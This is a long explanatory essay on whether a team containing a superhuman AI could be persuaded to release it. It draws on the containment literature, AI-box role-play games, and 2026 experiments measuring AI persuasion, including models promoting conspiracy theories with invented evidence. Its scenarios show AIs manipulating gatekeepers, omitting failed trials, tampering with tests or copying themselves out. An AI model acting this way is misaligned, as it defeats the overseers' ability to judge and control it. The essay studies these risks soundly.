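# Would the Team That Built a Powerful AI Agree to Release It? Persuasion, Unanimity and Human Gatekeepers

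## What does it mean to release a contained AI?

A contained AI is a system whose developers restrict its access to the outside world. They may run it on computers with no internet connection, let it act only inside a simulation, or limit it to answering a few people's questions by text. People release it when they decide to lift those restrictions. Writers on AI have discussed containment for decades, mostly as a way to study a machine more intelligent than its makers before it can do harm.

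Suppose ten people have built an AI that outdoes them at most intellectual work. It runs on isolated hardware, and they talk to it through a terminal. It has answered questions about medicine, engineering and its own design, and so far the answers have held up. The team must now decide whether to let it act in the world by running laboratories, deploying software, moving money and directing other machines. They have adopted a unanimity rule, so they will release the AI only if all ten agree. This makes each of them a gatekeeper, a person whose consent is required for release. If they wait, they lose whatever good the AI would have done in the meantime, but they can reconsider next month. They may not be able to reverse a release, because a system more capable than its makers could copy itself onto machines they do not control. Could all ten come to favour release, and would their agreement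 be a reason to think release is safe?

### Why contain an AI, and what containment costs

The team contains the AI because it does not yet know what the AI will do. A misaligned AI has aims that differ from those its developers intended, though these aims may seem harmless. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, recount the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's example of a machine built to play chess well, which hoards the world's resources to play better chess.

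Barrett and Baum also show where containment fits among the other defences. They drew a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace which combinations of failures cause an accident. The catastrophe at the top of their tree happens only if six conditions all hold, so preventing any one of them prevents it. Three concern the AI's power: machines can reach superintelligence by improving themselves, somebody builds the machine that starts the process, and containment fails. The other three concern its aims: the developers fail to make its goals safe, the AI does not make them safe on its own, and nothing deters it from acting on them. Barrett and Baum put no probabilities on the conditions, so the tree doesn't measure how large the danger is. Containment appeals to a cautious team because, as the tree shows, it can prevent the catastrophe even if the team has misjudged the AI's aims.

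A team that releases its AI gives up most of that protection on purpose. Some might remain, because Barrett and Baum also count as containment such things as other AIs that hold the first one in check. But a team with the only system of its kind has no such AIs, and after release its safety rests almost wholly on the AI's aims. (They note one dissent: Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt have argued that connecting an AI to the world could, in some circumstances, make it safer.)

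*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) discusses AI systems with general intelligence at or above the human level. It assumes that prudent teams will test such a system thoroughly before releasing it, but points out that the tests may themselves be dangerous. The system could have reasons to tamper with the test environment, copy itself onto the internet, or convince its developers and operators to do something dangerous.

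A team cannot remove that last possibility by better engineering alone. People cannot use an AI, or learn from it whether it is safe, unless it can tell them things, and an AI that can tell them things can influence them. Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether by good means or bad. A doctor who shows a patient an X-ray of a broken wrist is persuading the patient to accept a cast. Manipulation is persuasion that works through falsehood, selective evidence or pressure instead of good reasons. An AI that reported its nine successful trials in full and left out the failed tenth would be manipulating its readers, even if every sentence it wrote was true. The cure, the honest argument and the manipulation all arrive through the same text window, and the gatekeepers have to tell them apart by reading.

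### The gatekeeper in early writing on confined AI

Containment was a problem in computer security before it was a problem about AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson (1973) asked how to run a program so that it cannot pass information to any program except the one that started it. Roman Yampolskiy, in *The AI containment problem*, traces the confinement of AI back to Lampson and adopts his distinction between two kinds of channel. Legitimate channels are those designers build on purpose, such as a text terminal. Covert channels are those they never foresaw, and Yampolskiy's example is an AI that signals in Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. Covert channels are the natural worry with an ordinary program that might leak data. With an intelligent program, the terminal may be a greater worry, because engineers cannot remove it,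 as they could the fan, without losing the answers they built the machine to give.

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention humanity need make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes this passage and discusses a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler to confine superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge thought such confinement was hopeless. He compared the machine to a person locked at home with a limited data connection to masters who think a million times more slowly. Given some years of their own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. If a master spent one minute on a message, the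 prisoner would have the equivalent of almost two years to plan the next one.

This picture depends on the assumption that more time to think makes a mind more persuasive. Vinge himself doubted that speed was what mattered, and asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight. His second objection to Drexler, which did not depend on persuasion, was that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition between humans would favour the unrestricted kind.

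In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky questioned whether a gatekeeper could keep refusing to release an AI. In a short dialogue he wrote, one speaker proposes sealing the AI in hardware with a single line to its programmers, who would keep it there until they were convinced it was safe. The speaker insists that no argument could move such a gatekeeper, because "I can always just say no." The other replies that a mind well beyond the human level would make the gatekeeper want to say yes. Yudkowsky had tested the question in a role-play he called the AI-box experiment, with one person as the AI and one as the gatekeeper. He also listed harder versions for others to run. In one, which closely resembles the situation of the ten people above, a committee may free the AI only when its members act in unison. The AI can talk secretly with any of them, and each member can report the conversation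 to the rest, truthfully or falsely.

The philosopher David Chalmers brought the subject to academic philosophy. *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog account of a talk he gave that year, records his reasoning. He thought simulated evolution was the most plausible route to machines beyond human intelligence, so people could raise them in a virtual world. He also considered this the safest approach. The rule was "no red pills", after the pill in *The Matrix* that lets people out of a simulation. If nothing could get out, the singularity (his term for a runaway growth in machine intelligence) would be leakproof.

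In 2010 Chalmers worked the idea out in full and concluded that a truly leakproof simulated world was impossible, or at any rate pointless. To learn anything from the simulation people must observe it, and what they observe affects them. The creators will also presumably keep some means of giving the AI wider access, and much of the benefit they hope for depends on that access. An AI that could talk to them might describe the diseases it would cure and the people who will die in the coming months without its help. An AI far more intelligent than humans could use knowledge of human psychology to work out which messages would get it released. Chalmers thought it might manage this without any conversation, simply by behaving in the right way under observation. Information must therefore be kept from leaking in as well, which means that people can't talk to the AI or give it texts about human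 beings. The language models of 2026 break that condition during training, because they learn from enormous quantities of human writing.

Chalmers still saw a use for containment. He thought it reasonable to expect at least an initial period in which people could watch early systems without handing them control. He suggested that people then lower the barriers in steps, allowing limited communication first and giving the systems physical bodies and access to their own code much later.

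Two responses soon followed. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) treated Chalmers's ideal as an engineering task and proposed a protocol for more secure confinement, which might delay the harm while people used the machine's intelligence. He considers secure long-term confinement unlikely and hopes mainly to give researchers more time. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examined various methods of controlling an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. It found considerable difficulties even with so narrow a design.

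Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) later tried to settle the matter mathematically in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They assume that a superintelligence would include every program that a universal computer can run, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would require simulating all of this in advance to check for harm, which the theory of computation shows is impossible. The result is weaker than the title suggests, because it only rules out a guarantee that covers every possible program. A team may still be able to contain one particular system, and the theorem does not address whether ten people can refuse a request.

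None of these writers had a superhuman machine to examine. They are most confident that talk alone would free a machine when it is far more intelligent than people, and we can infer much less from their view about a system that is only somewhat better at arguing than its gatekeepers.

### Three things called release

An AI company in 2026 has several barriers between its AI and the outside world and can remove them separately, whereas most of this literature assumes a single barrier.

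The most familiar kind of release is a public launch, in which a company lets customers use the AI. This exposes the company to millions of strangers, some of them malicious, and to uses that nobody tested. Whether the company can reverse the launch depends on how customers get the model. If they reach it through the company's own servers, the company can withdraw it in an afternoon, though it can't undo harm already done. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can keep a copy and the company can't recall it.

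Wider use inside the company attracts less notice. More employees get access, and they hand the AI more of the work, perhaps including research on its successor. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports a debate at both companies over whether to stop launching their most advanced models and use them only internally. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," though it looks like the cautious choice. In one of her examples, unreleased models were behind the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and so harmed people who had no access to them. Internal use can also bring benefits before launch, as when an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Some consequences of internal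 use are hard to undo, even though the company owns the machines. If a misaligned AI has helped to write the company's security software or train the next model, switching it off leaves that work in place.

Freedom to act unsupervised is a different sort of permission, which a company can grant with or without a launch. It lets the AI take actions that have real effects without a person approving each one. A chatbot with a hundred million users, all of whom read its answers before doing anything, may have less of this freedom than a single AI agent with an administrator's password in one data centre. If the AI is misaligned, this permission carries the highest stakes and is the least certain to be reversible, because the team can withdraw it only if the AI has not put itself beyond their control. Chalmers also saw a moral obstacle to reversal. He thought switching off a simulation would be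 a form of genocide if the systems in it were conscious, so a team able to end its experiment might have no right to do so.

For the ten gatekeepers, releasing the AI means letting it act unsupervised. They could agree to publish its medical findings, or to let more colleagues question it, and still disagree about whether to release it.

### Three routes to a unanimous yes

The ten might all agree because the case for release is sound, meaning that the AI's aims are what its developers intended, the tests are good enough to show it, and the benefits justify the remaining risk. Competent people who looked at the evidence would then agree to release the AI, much as competent engineers agree on the load a bridge can bear.

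The team might also make a mistake without any influence from the AI. Its members might be tired, or rushing because a rival is close behind. All ten might also rely on the same flawed safety test, in which case their votes would provide about as much information as one vote.

The AI might also persuade the team to release it. This route can overlap with a sound case, since an AI with good aims may argue for its release honestly and be right. Release happens through persuasion if at least one of the ten would have refused had the AI said nothing on the subject. The team's agreement then depends on whether the AI was honest with them, which is one of the things they contained it to find out.

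These routes may look much the same to the gatekeepers, because each of them has reasons that seem good and people who have been manipulated usually don't know it. We therefore can't tell from a unanimous vote of ten which route the team took, and need other evidence. The following sections examine each route in turn. For persuasion, they cover role-plays and measurements of how far AI systems now change people's minds. For the sound case, they cover the arguments about what release could save or destroy, and for unaided error, the theory of group decisions and the conduct of companies that make such decisions.

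## Can a person who has resolved to refuse be talked into it?

Some people, like the first speaker in Yudkowsky's dialogue, were sure that no argument could make them release an AI. Yudkowsky devised the AI-box experiment to show them that they were wrong, as he explained in a 2002 mailing-list message, *Re: AI-Box Experiments*.

### The rules

Two people chat privately by text. One plays a contained AI far more intelligent than any human. The other plays a gatekeeper who has the power and the right to release the AI, but who may resolve beforehand, as firmly as they like, to refuse. They talk for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper still refuses at the end, the AI player pays them a small sum, which was $10 in the first game.

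Yudkowsky's first two games had only a minimum time and a promise of secrecy. He wrote out the full rules afterwards, though he says he had followed the AI player's side of them in both games. Under these rules, the AI player may lie and threaten within the story but may not offer or threaten anything real. For example, they can promise the gatekeeper eternal life but not a hundred dollars. The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so it doesn't count if a trick question gets them to type the words of release, or if they accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape.

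The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up but doesn't have to be reasonable. They can drop out of character, argue illogically or admit that the AI is right and refuse anyway. They also settle any dispute about the rules. A critic on the mailing list asked what would stop the AI player from cheating, and Yudkowsky answered that only the gatekeeper can announce a release, so the AI player can't win without the gatekeeper's consent.

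The AI player's main advantage is control over the facts of the imagined world. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say the AI has provided one, and within the game it works. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can say that a week has passed. If the gatekeeper inspects the AI's code, they see whatever the AI player says is there, though they can still choose not to care.

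Neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree. In a second message two days after the first, Yudkowsky (2002) said he made this rule because people who read a transcript would decide that the argument wouldn't have worked on them, and would go on thinking themselves immune. He may well be right, but the secrecy also prevents anyone from finding out what persuaded the gatekeeper, and whether it would persuade a person guarding a real AI.

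### The games

Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and against David McFadzean that July, staking $20 on the second game. Both men let him out. By the end of 2008 he had played three more games, which he describes in *Shut up and do the impossible!* In these the gatekeepers put up the money, offering him sums such as $5,000 if he could persuade them. He checked that they could afford it, won the first game and lost the next two. Then he stopped, because he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose. All he has revealed about his method is that he "just did it the hard way," with no clever trick.

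The two losses are hard to interpret. These gatekeepers had far more money at stake than Russell and McFadzean, but they were also a different sort of opponent. Yudkowsky had at first played only against people who advocated containment and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, whereas the later ones struck him as merely curious. The stakes, the opponents or plain chance could each explain the change. The win is more informative. Many people who heard about the first two games supposed that the gatekeepers didn't much care about ten or twenty dollars, and that explanation fits poorly with someone who had offered thousands. (It doesn't fail completely, since a person who bets that much out of curiosity may not greatly mind losing it.)

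The fullest record of repeated play comes from Tuxedage, a member of the online forum LessWrong. He lost his first game as the AI, early in 2013, to a gatekeeper who held out for six hours. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* describes how, later that year, he beat a stranger called SoundLogic, who had won every earlier game as gatekeeper and stood to lose $40. Tuxedage had tightened the rules so that the gatekeeper had to read and answer every message and could not browse other websites during the game. His opponent from the first game read the log and confirmed that Tuxedage had kept to the rules. The second win in the title came when he played as gatekeeper and the AI player gave up after 80 minutes.

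Readers later asked SoundLogic whether he stood by his decision. He was unsure at first, but after some thought said he didn't. He thought it had been more than a momentary lapse, and suggested that Tuxedage had induced a "let the AI out of the box phase" in him. Only $40 was at stake in the game. The ten gatekeepers of the previous section could be in much worse trouble, since they may not be able to reverse a release, and an AI would need to change their minds only long enough for them to release it.

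So many people then challenged Tuxedage that he chose the two highest bidders, who each paid $300 and would have owed $750 if he had won. *AI Box Experiment Update #3* reports that he lost both games. One opponent, Alexei, had dismissed the earlier releases as "weak sauce". Before the game, he had the rules changed so that the gatekeeper, not the AI player, decided what was true in the imagined world. The other, who stayed anonymous, resisted for five hours. Both said they had come close to giving in, and Alexei believed he would have lost under the original rules. Tuxedage later beat another anonymous gatekeeper and gave his record as three wins and three losses. This included the game he won as gatekeeper, so he had won two and lost three as the AI. He could not tell whether he was good at the game, and thought that gatekeepers who had paid to play might have talked themselves into being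 impressed.

Logs of these games are rare, but pinkgothic (2015) published one, with the opponent's consent, in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*. The gatekeeper, Tarwedge, had put the chance of losing at 0%. He released the AI after two hours and 32 minutes. He could have ended the game and won at the agreed time of two and a half hours, but he had forgotten to check the clock. His computer restarted during the game, so the log is incomplete and the players reconstructed part of it from memory. An outsider who reviewed it accepted the win, with the one reservation that the players had agreed that competent staff had built the AI, which may have made Tarwedge more trusting.

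Readers reacted to the log as Yudkowsky had predicted. One wrote that nobody worried about an unfriendly AI would do what Tarwedge did, or at least that they wouldn't do it themselves. But the log still convinced this reader that somebody would release a real AI in much the same way. Another reader didn't believe the result.

*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (Datawitch, 2024) describes a defeat from the gatekeeper's side. Datawitch had thought it impossible to lose to someone of roughly equal abilities, and planned to concede every argument and still refuse. After about four hours against a housemate, Ra, Datawitch typed the words that released the AI and put their head down on the desk, exhausted. The game had no money at stake and had not been announced publicly beforehand. When asked, Datawitch thought the same approach would work a second time, and faster.

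Other AI players have made no progress. In *Gatekeeper Victory: AI Box Reflection*, Double describes preparing an opening message to frighten the gatekeeper into quitting. The gatekeeper replied "Acknowledged." Double had little else planned, carried on for a while and then forfeited. An ordinary player may be unable to persuade a gatekeeper who has decided to answer like this, and even Tuxedage advises gatekeepers that they should win by default.

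### Why the results give no success rate

Here are the fourteen games above for which the AI player is known and the result is clear.

| AI player | Games | Released | Refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Yudkowsky | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Tuxedage | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Tuxedage's opponent when he was gatekeeper | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| pinkgothic | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ra | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Double | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 7 | 7 |

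The even split matches a figure that circulates among people who discuss the game. The essay *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, for example, puts the AI's success rate at about half. But this is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a gatekeeper gives in. The fourteen games were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 23% to 77%.

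People write up surprising games, and a gatekeeper who says no for two hours has little to tell. Several seem to have told nobody until the subject came up. Readers who replied to Datawitch mentioned games they had won easily as gatekeepers, and one wondered whether such wins usually go unreported. SoundLogic's earlier wins are missing from the table for the same reason. This underreporting can badly distort the results. Suppose gatekeepers release the AI in one game out of ten, and players report every release but only one refusal in nine. Of 100 games, 10 end in release and 90 in refusal, and players report 10 of each. Anyone counting the reports would conclude that the AI wins half the time.

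The largest series of games is also missing from the table. Justin Corwin reported playing 26 games, with no time limit, against people he had approached himself, and winning many but not all of them. One of Tuxedage's readers vaguely remembered what seems to be this series, and recalled that every gatekeeper gave in except a woman who considered AI research immoral and would not discuss it past a certain point. If that memory is right, including the series would greatly raise the overall proportion of releases, but the increase would depend on one player's own report.

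The players also selected themselves. Gatekeepers have mostly been people who enjoy arguing about AI online and wanted to know what losing would feel like. People willing to play the AI are scarcer, and few of them play for long. Yudkowsky stopped playing, pinkgothic was shaking afterwards and doesn't intend to play the role again, and Tuxedage raised his price to $3,000, hoping nobody would pay. We therefore know little about how a skilled negotiator would do against an ordinary person, and nothing about how one would do against an engineer whose job is to guard an AI.

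One of Datawitch's readers pointed out that when the log is secret, the AI player may have persuaded the gatekeeper only to *say* that they had released the AI. Someone who wanted the public to worry more about AI might readily agree to that. The reader suggested that a trusted third party read the logs and answer a few questions, such as whether the AI player had offered a bribe. Tuxedage and pinkgothic did something close to this. For Yudkowsky's games we have only the players' word, and Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

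A bet would be another way to check. One reader offered to play gatekeeper and stake $10,000 against an AI player's $1,000. An AI player who won half their games would make $4,500 a game on average, and one who won one in eleven would break even. The reader predicted that nobody would accept, and nobody who replied did. This suggests that the AI's chances against a determined gatekeeper are low, but the evidence is weak because many people with a fair chance of winning would still hesitate to risk $1,000 on one unpleasant evening.

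### What the games establish

Seven gatekeepers in these accounts resolved to refuse and were then persuaded to give in, and a single case is enough to show that this can happen. All seven could have been pretending or never have tried to resist, but that is hard to reconcile with the evidence. One log was published, outsiders read others, and some gatekeepers lost money and were embarrassed by the result. Unlike I. J. Good's machine and Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner, which were imaginary, the persuaders were people of ordinary intelligence using only text.

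The games also suggest that people predict their own resistance poorly. Tarwedge gave the AI no chance, SoundLogic gave it between 1% and 10%, and Datawitch thought losing was impossible, but all three lost. Alexei (2%) and the anonymous gatekeeper (under 1%) turned out to be right, but both said afterwards that they had been far too confident. Alexei explained that he had thought he was unlikely to be persuaded because he couldn't think of an argument that would persuade him. That mostly reflected the limits of his imagination. Tuxedage, who played the AI, was just as wrong in the other direction, giving himself a 90% chance in one of the games he lost and 85% in the other. If one of our ten gatekeepers assures the rest that nothing could change their mind, that is very weak evidence that that person will keep refusing.

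Critics of the game have a good reason to doubt that real gatekeepers would give in often. Prisoners have every reason to talk their way out, and hardly any succeed. The essay on *The Lord of the Rings* argues that if the state locked up Yudkowsky himself, nobody would expect him to be free within a few hours. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a forum thread started by Byzantine Laser, a contributor called Arenamontanus suggested that this is because a prisoner who wins over a guard still has to get past a system of checks and penalties, which can be much harder to persuade than a person. In all the AI-box games above, one person decided alone, so the results don't show how much it helps to require several people's consent.

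Another contributor to that thread suggested parole boards instead, which may be a better comparison for our ten gatekeepers. Unlike a prison guard, a parole board has to consider whether a prisoner deserves to leave. It exists to let some prisoners go, so it has to listen to them, and a prisoner who is dangerous but convincing has a real chance of release. The team likewise hopes to release its AI one day and is looking for reasons to believe that it can.

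### Which way the game is biased

Several features of the game make release less likely than it would be with a real superhuman AI. The AI player is human, has only a few hours, and can offer nothing real. A real AI could spend months doing useful work and earning the team's trust before anybody discussed release. It could also escape by means that the rules disallow, such as a design with a hidden flaw. When readers objected that the stakes were imaginary, Datawitch replied that they may be lower than in reality, but the gatekeeper's task is also easier, because nobody has to hold out against a superintelligence in eight-hour shifts every working day.

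Other features make release more likely. Most obviously, nothing happens when the gatekeeper gives in. One of Datawitch's readers expected to hold out far longer if the world might end than for "$25 and some internet points". A gatekeeper who is tired, upset or curious can end the game by typing three words, and some may release the AI just to make the conversation stop. Double's plan depended entirely on the gatekeeper wanting the conversation to stop, and commenters protested that a real gatekeeper would walk away and have the machine shut down.

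The rules also take away the gatekeeper's ordinary defences against a clever argument. When a stranger gives us a long argument and we can't find the flaw, the sensible response is to sleep on it and ask other people. In the game, the AI player can announce that the night has passed and that the world's best scientists found no errors. Alexei presumably saw the danger, because he asked to have this power removed before he put up his money. He won, though one game proves little. A real team would have the same protection and more, because it could test the cure for cancer on cells in a dish and the AI couldn't decide the result.

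These biases push the results in opposite directions, and nobody has measured them, so we can't correct for them. Arenamontanus thought researchers ought to run the experiment properly and publish it with the transcripts. If they registered every game in advance, chose the gatekeepers at random and paid them enough to make refusal worthwhile, they might learn how often one person can persuade another to release the AI. They would still not have reproduced the position of a team with a real AI, for a reason that has little to do with the AI player's skill.

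In the game, the gatekeeper loses nothing by refusing and may even earn $10. They did not spend years building the AI, and they have no use for it. The ten gatekeepers built theirs in order to use it, and each refusal means another month without the medicines and machines it might have produced. They also resolved to refuse only until they had good enough reasons to agree, and the AI can help to supply those reasons. It therefore faces an easier task than Yudkowsky did, because the ten already hope it will satisfy them, whereas his gatekeepers had flatly resolved to refuse and had nothing to gain by giving in.

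## How persuasive are AI systems now?

In the AI-box games, a person played the AI. Researchers can now test real AI systems as persuaders, and they have set them against some of the most practised arguers they could hire. The experiments described here mainly measured how far a short conversation moves a stranger's opinion. That is a milder effect than persuading someone to release a contained AI, which none of the experiments tested.

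### AI against expert human persuaders

The largest comparison of AI and human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which the UK AI Security Institute supported. The team preregistered four experiments, filing their plans publicly before collecting any data. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

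Three of the four worked the same way. A listener rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100. Software then paired them at random with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, for comparison, a chatbot that talked about something unrelated to politics. The two exchanged text messages, typically for about 14 minutes, and the listener rated the proposal again. Nobody told the listeners whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, instructed to argue mainly by giving information.

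To give the humans a better chance, the researchers recruited three groups of skilled persuaders as well as ordinary members of the public. The first group was the top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The second was 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and the third was 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the topics and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. The best persuader in each of the three skilled groups won £1,000.

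| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The shifts are relative to the unrelated chat, and each has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The AI moved listeners by about 13 points in all. After allowing for chance, the researchers found nobody among the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments who did better.

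Among listeners who opposed the proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. Some of these people would probably have crossed the midpoint of the scale anyway, since few people give exactly the same rating twice. The gap between the AI and human figures is therefore more informative than the 48% alone.

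The fourth experiment tested behaviour by giving listeners a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an assessment for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that we may learn little about real donations from fractions of a pound. We learn even less from them about decisions to give up control of an AI.

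The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the listeners five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, they found no remaining effect on giving. A team could benefit from this fading by waiting before it acts on a change of mind.

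### Why the AI won

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. To see whether speed and length explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues added a handicapped AI to their second experiment, whose replies averaged 55 words and arrived after about 92 seconds. They also brought back 43 of the debaters and gave them eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place.

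Coaching did not clearly improve the debaters' performance, and the AI at full speed still beat them by 4.1 points. The estimated difference between the debaters and the handicapped AI was zero.

The handicap reduced the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Listeners thought the handicapped AI's arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less from it, while their sense of being understood fell only about half as much. Across all the groups, human and AI, the average number of claims predicted the size of the shift very closely. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular listener. People may also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The data fit all three explanations. It is also unclear whether length or speed mattered more, because the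 handicap changed both together.

The number of claims affected persuasion more than their accuracy did. False claims persuaded listeners about as much as true ones, and listeners who heard a higher share of false claims were barely more likely to suspect their partner of making things up.

This is partly good news for a team guarding an AI. The listeners had little chance to check anything, because the software ended the conversation if either side went quiet for four minutes. The ten gatekeepers can take a month over a document and can make the AI keep its answers short. But a team that accepts only fifty words at a time will get little use from its AI, because the evidence for something like a new drug may run to hundreds of pages.

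### True claims and false ones

Listening to an AI is riskier for a team if the AI can persuade people of false claims as well as true ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether AI can do this in an experiment with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, such as the idea that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. An AI was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. Nearly all the theories were false, so an AI that argued for one was nearly always misleading the participant.

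In the first of four studies, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief in a theory by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory, and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference could have been due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o was also about equally persuasive in both directions. Large changes of mind were more common towards the truth, with 16% of those who heard the case against a theory moving by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. But in the first study, even the people the AI had misled trusted AI more afterwards.

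Costello and colleagues then told the AI to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by about 11 points when it argued against a theory, but raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued for one. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so and often argued against it.

When it did comply, it could still mislead people without saying anything false, by choosing suggestive facts and omitting their context. An AI that leaves a failed trial out of its report manipulates people in the same way.

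Newer models differed sharply when the researchers asked them to promote a conspiracy theory and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can evidently build a capable model that resists a request to deceive people about conspiracy theories. But the ten can't infer from this that their own AI would be honest about itself, a subject in which it may have a stake.

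After the AI had argued for a theory, participants had a second conversation in which an AI rebutted the false claims, and their belief in the theory fell below its starting level. This correction depended on researchers who knew the first AI had misled people and could supply another to rebut it. A team that is still trying to find out whether its AI is honest does not know whether it has been misled.

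### How much the AI needs to know about its listener

Chalmers expected an AI to use its knowledge of human psychology to find the messages that would get it released. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that a model may need less of this knowledge than expected. Theory of mind is the ability to understand what other people believe and want. The study examined whether OpenAI's o3 model could find these things out in conversation and plan what to say accordingly.

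Researchers devised a game in which a persuader tries to get another player to choose a particular one of three proposals. In one version, the proposals concern AI policy, and each may raise or lower the safety and control of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. The persuader knows all these effects, but the other player knows only some. For example, the persuader may want A, while the other player initially prefers C but would choose B if they knew everything. To win, the persuader has to reveal the facts that favour A and withhold those that favour B.

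In the first experiment, the other player was a simple program that responded only to relevant facts. When the researchers showed persuaders the program's information and preferences, o3 won 65% of its games and humans won 22%. When the researchers hid these, so that persuaders had to ask for them, o3 won 6%, no better than chance, and humans won 29%. o3 asked fewer questions than people did and disclosed far more facts, including ones that hurt its case.

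o3's weakness mattered much less against people. In a second experiment, human players took the program's role, with preferences the researchers had assigned to them. When the information was hidden, o3 won 51% of games, compared with 34% for human persuaders, a difference that could be due to chance. When it could see the information, o3 won 66%, compared with 35% for humans. The third experiment used people's real preferences, and o3 won 94% of the games in which it could see them, compared with 54% for humans.

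That last figure rests on only 18 games, and the researchers had to discard more than half the games in the third experiment, mostly because the target's first choice didn't match their stated preferences. The pattern still fits Hackenburg and colleagues' findings, since o3 again supplied much more information than its human rivals. Human targets also helped o3 by cooperating, since they could volunteer what they cared about, whereas the program answered only when asked.

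These results suggest that keeping an AI ignorant of human psychology, as Chalmers's rule required, would give a team only limited protection if the AI can produce plenty of arguments. An AI that has worked with the same ten people for months will probably have learned what each of them knows and cares about, which puts it closer to the condition in which o3 did best.

### Sympathy and attachment

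An AI may also influence people without making an argument. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, treats relationship-seeking as a separate capability from persuasion and deception.

The best-known case is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was testing the company's language model LaMDA. After months of conversation, in which the model told him it feared being switched off, he became convinced that it was sentient. He went to the press in June 2022 and tried to find the model a lawyer. Google said the evidence did not support his claim and fired him that July. LaMDA was far weaker than today's systems, and there is no reason to think it had any plan to win him over. Yet a man whose job was to examine it took its side against his employer. His colleagues had access to the same model and mostly disagreed with him, so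 his case shows that one insider can become convinced in this way, but not that a whole team is likely to.

Attachment has since become much more common. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026 despite further protests. The restoration shows that users' affection for a model can change what a company does with it, although OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep its subscribers happy.

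Experiments in 2026 offer some indirect evidence. The listeners in the charity study rated the AI as more empathetic than the professional canvassers and more enjoyable to talk to. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, whether the AI was arguing for a conspiracy theory or against one. We can't tell from this how far affection would move a gatekeeper. Sympathy could matter more to the ten than to most users, though, because they keep the AI confined and may feel responsible for it.

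### Outside the laboratory

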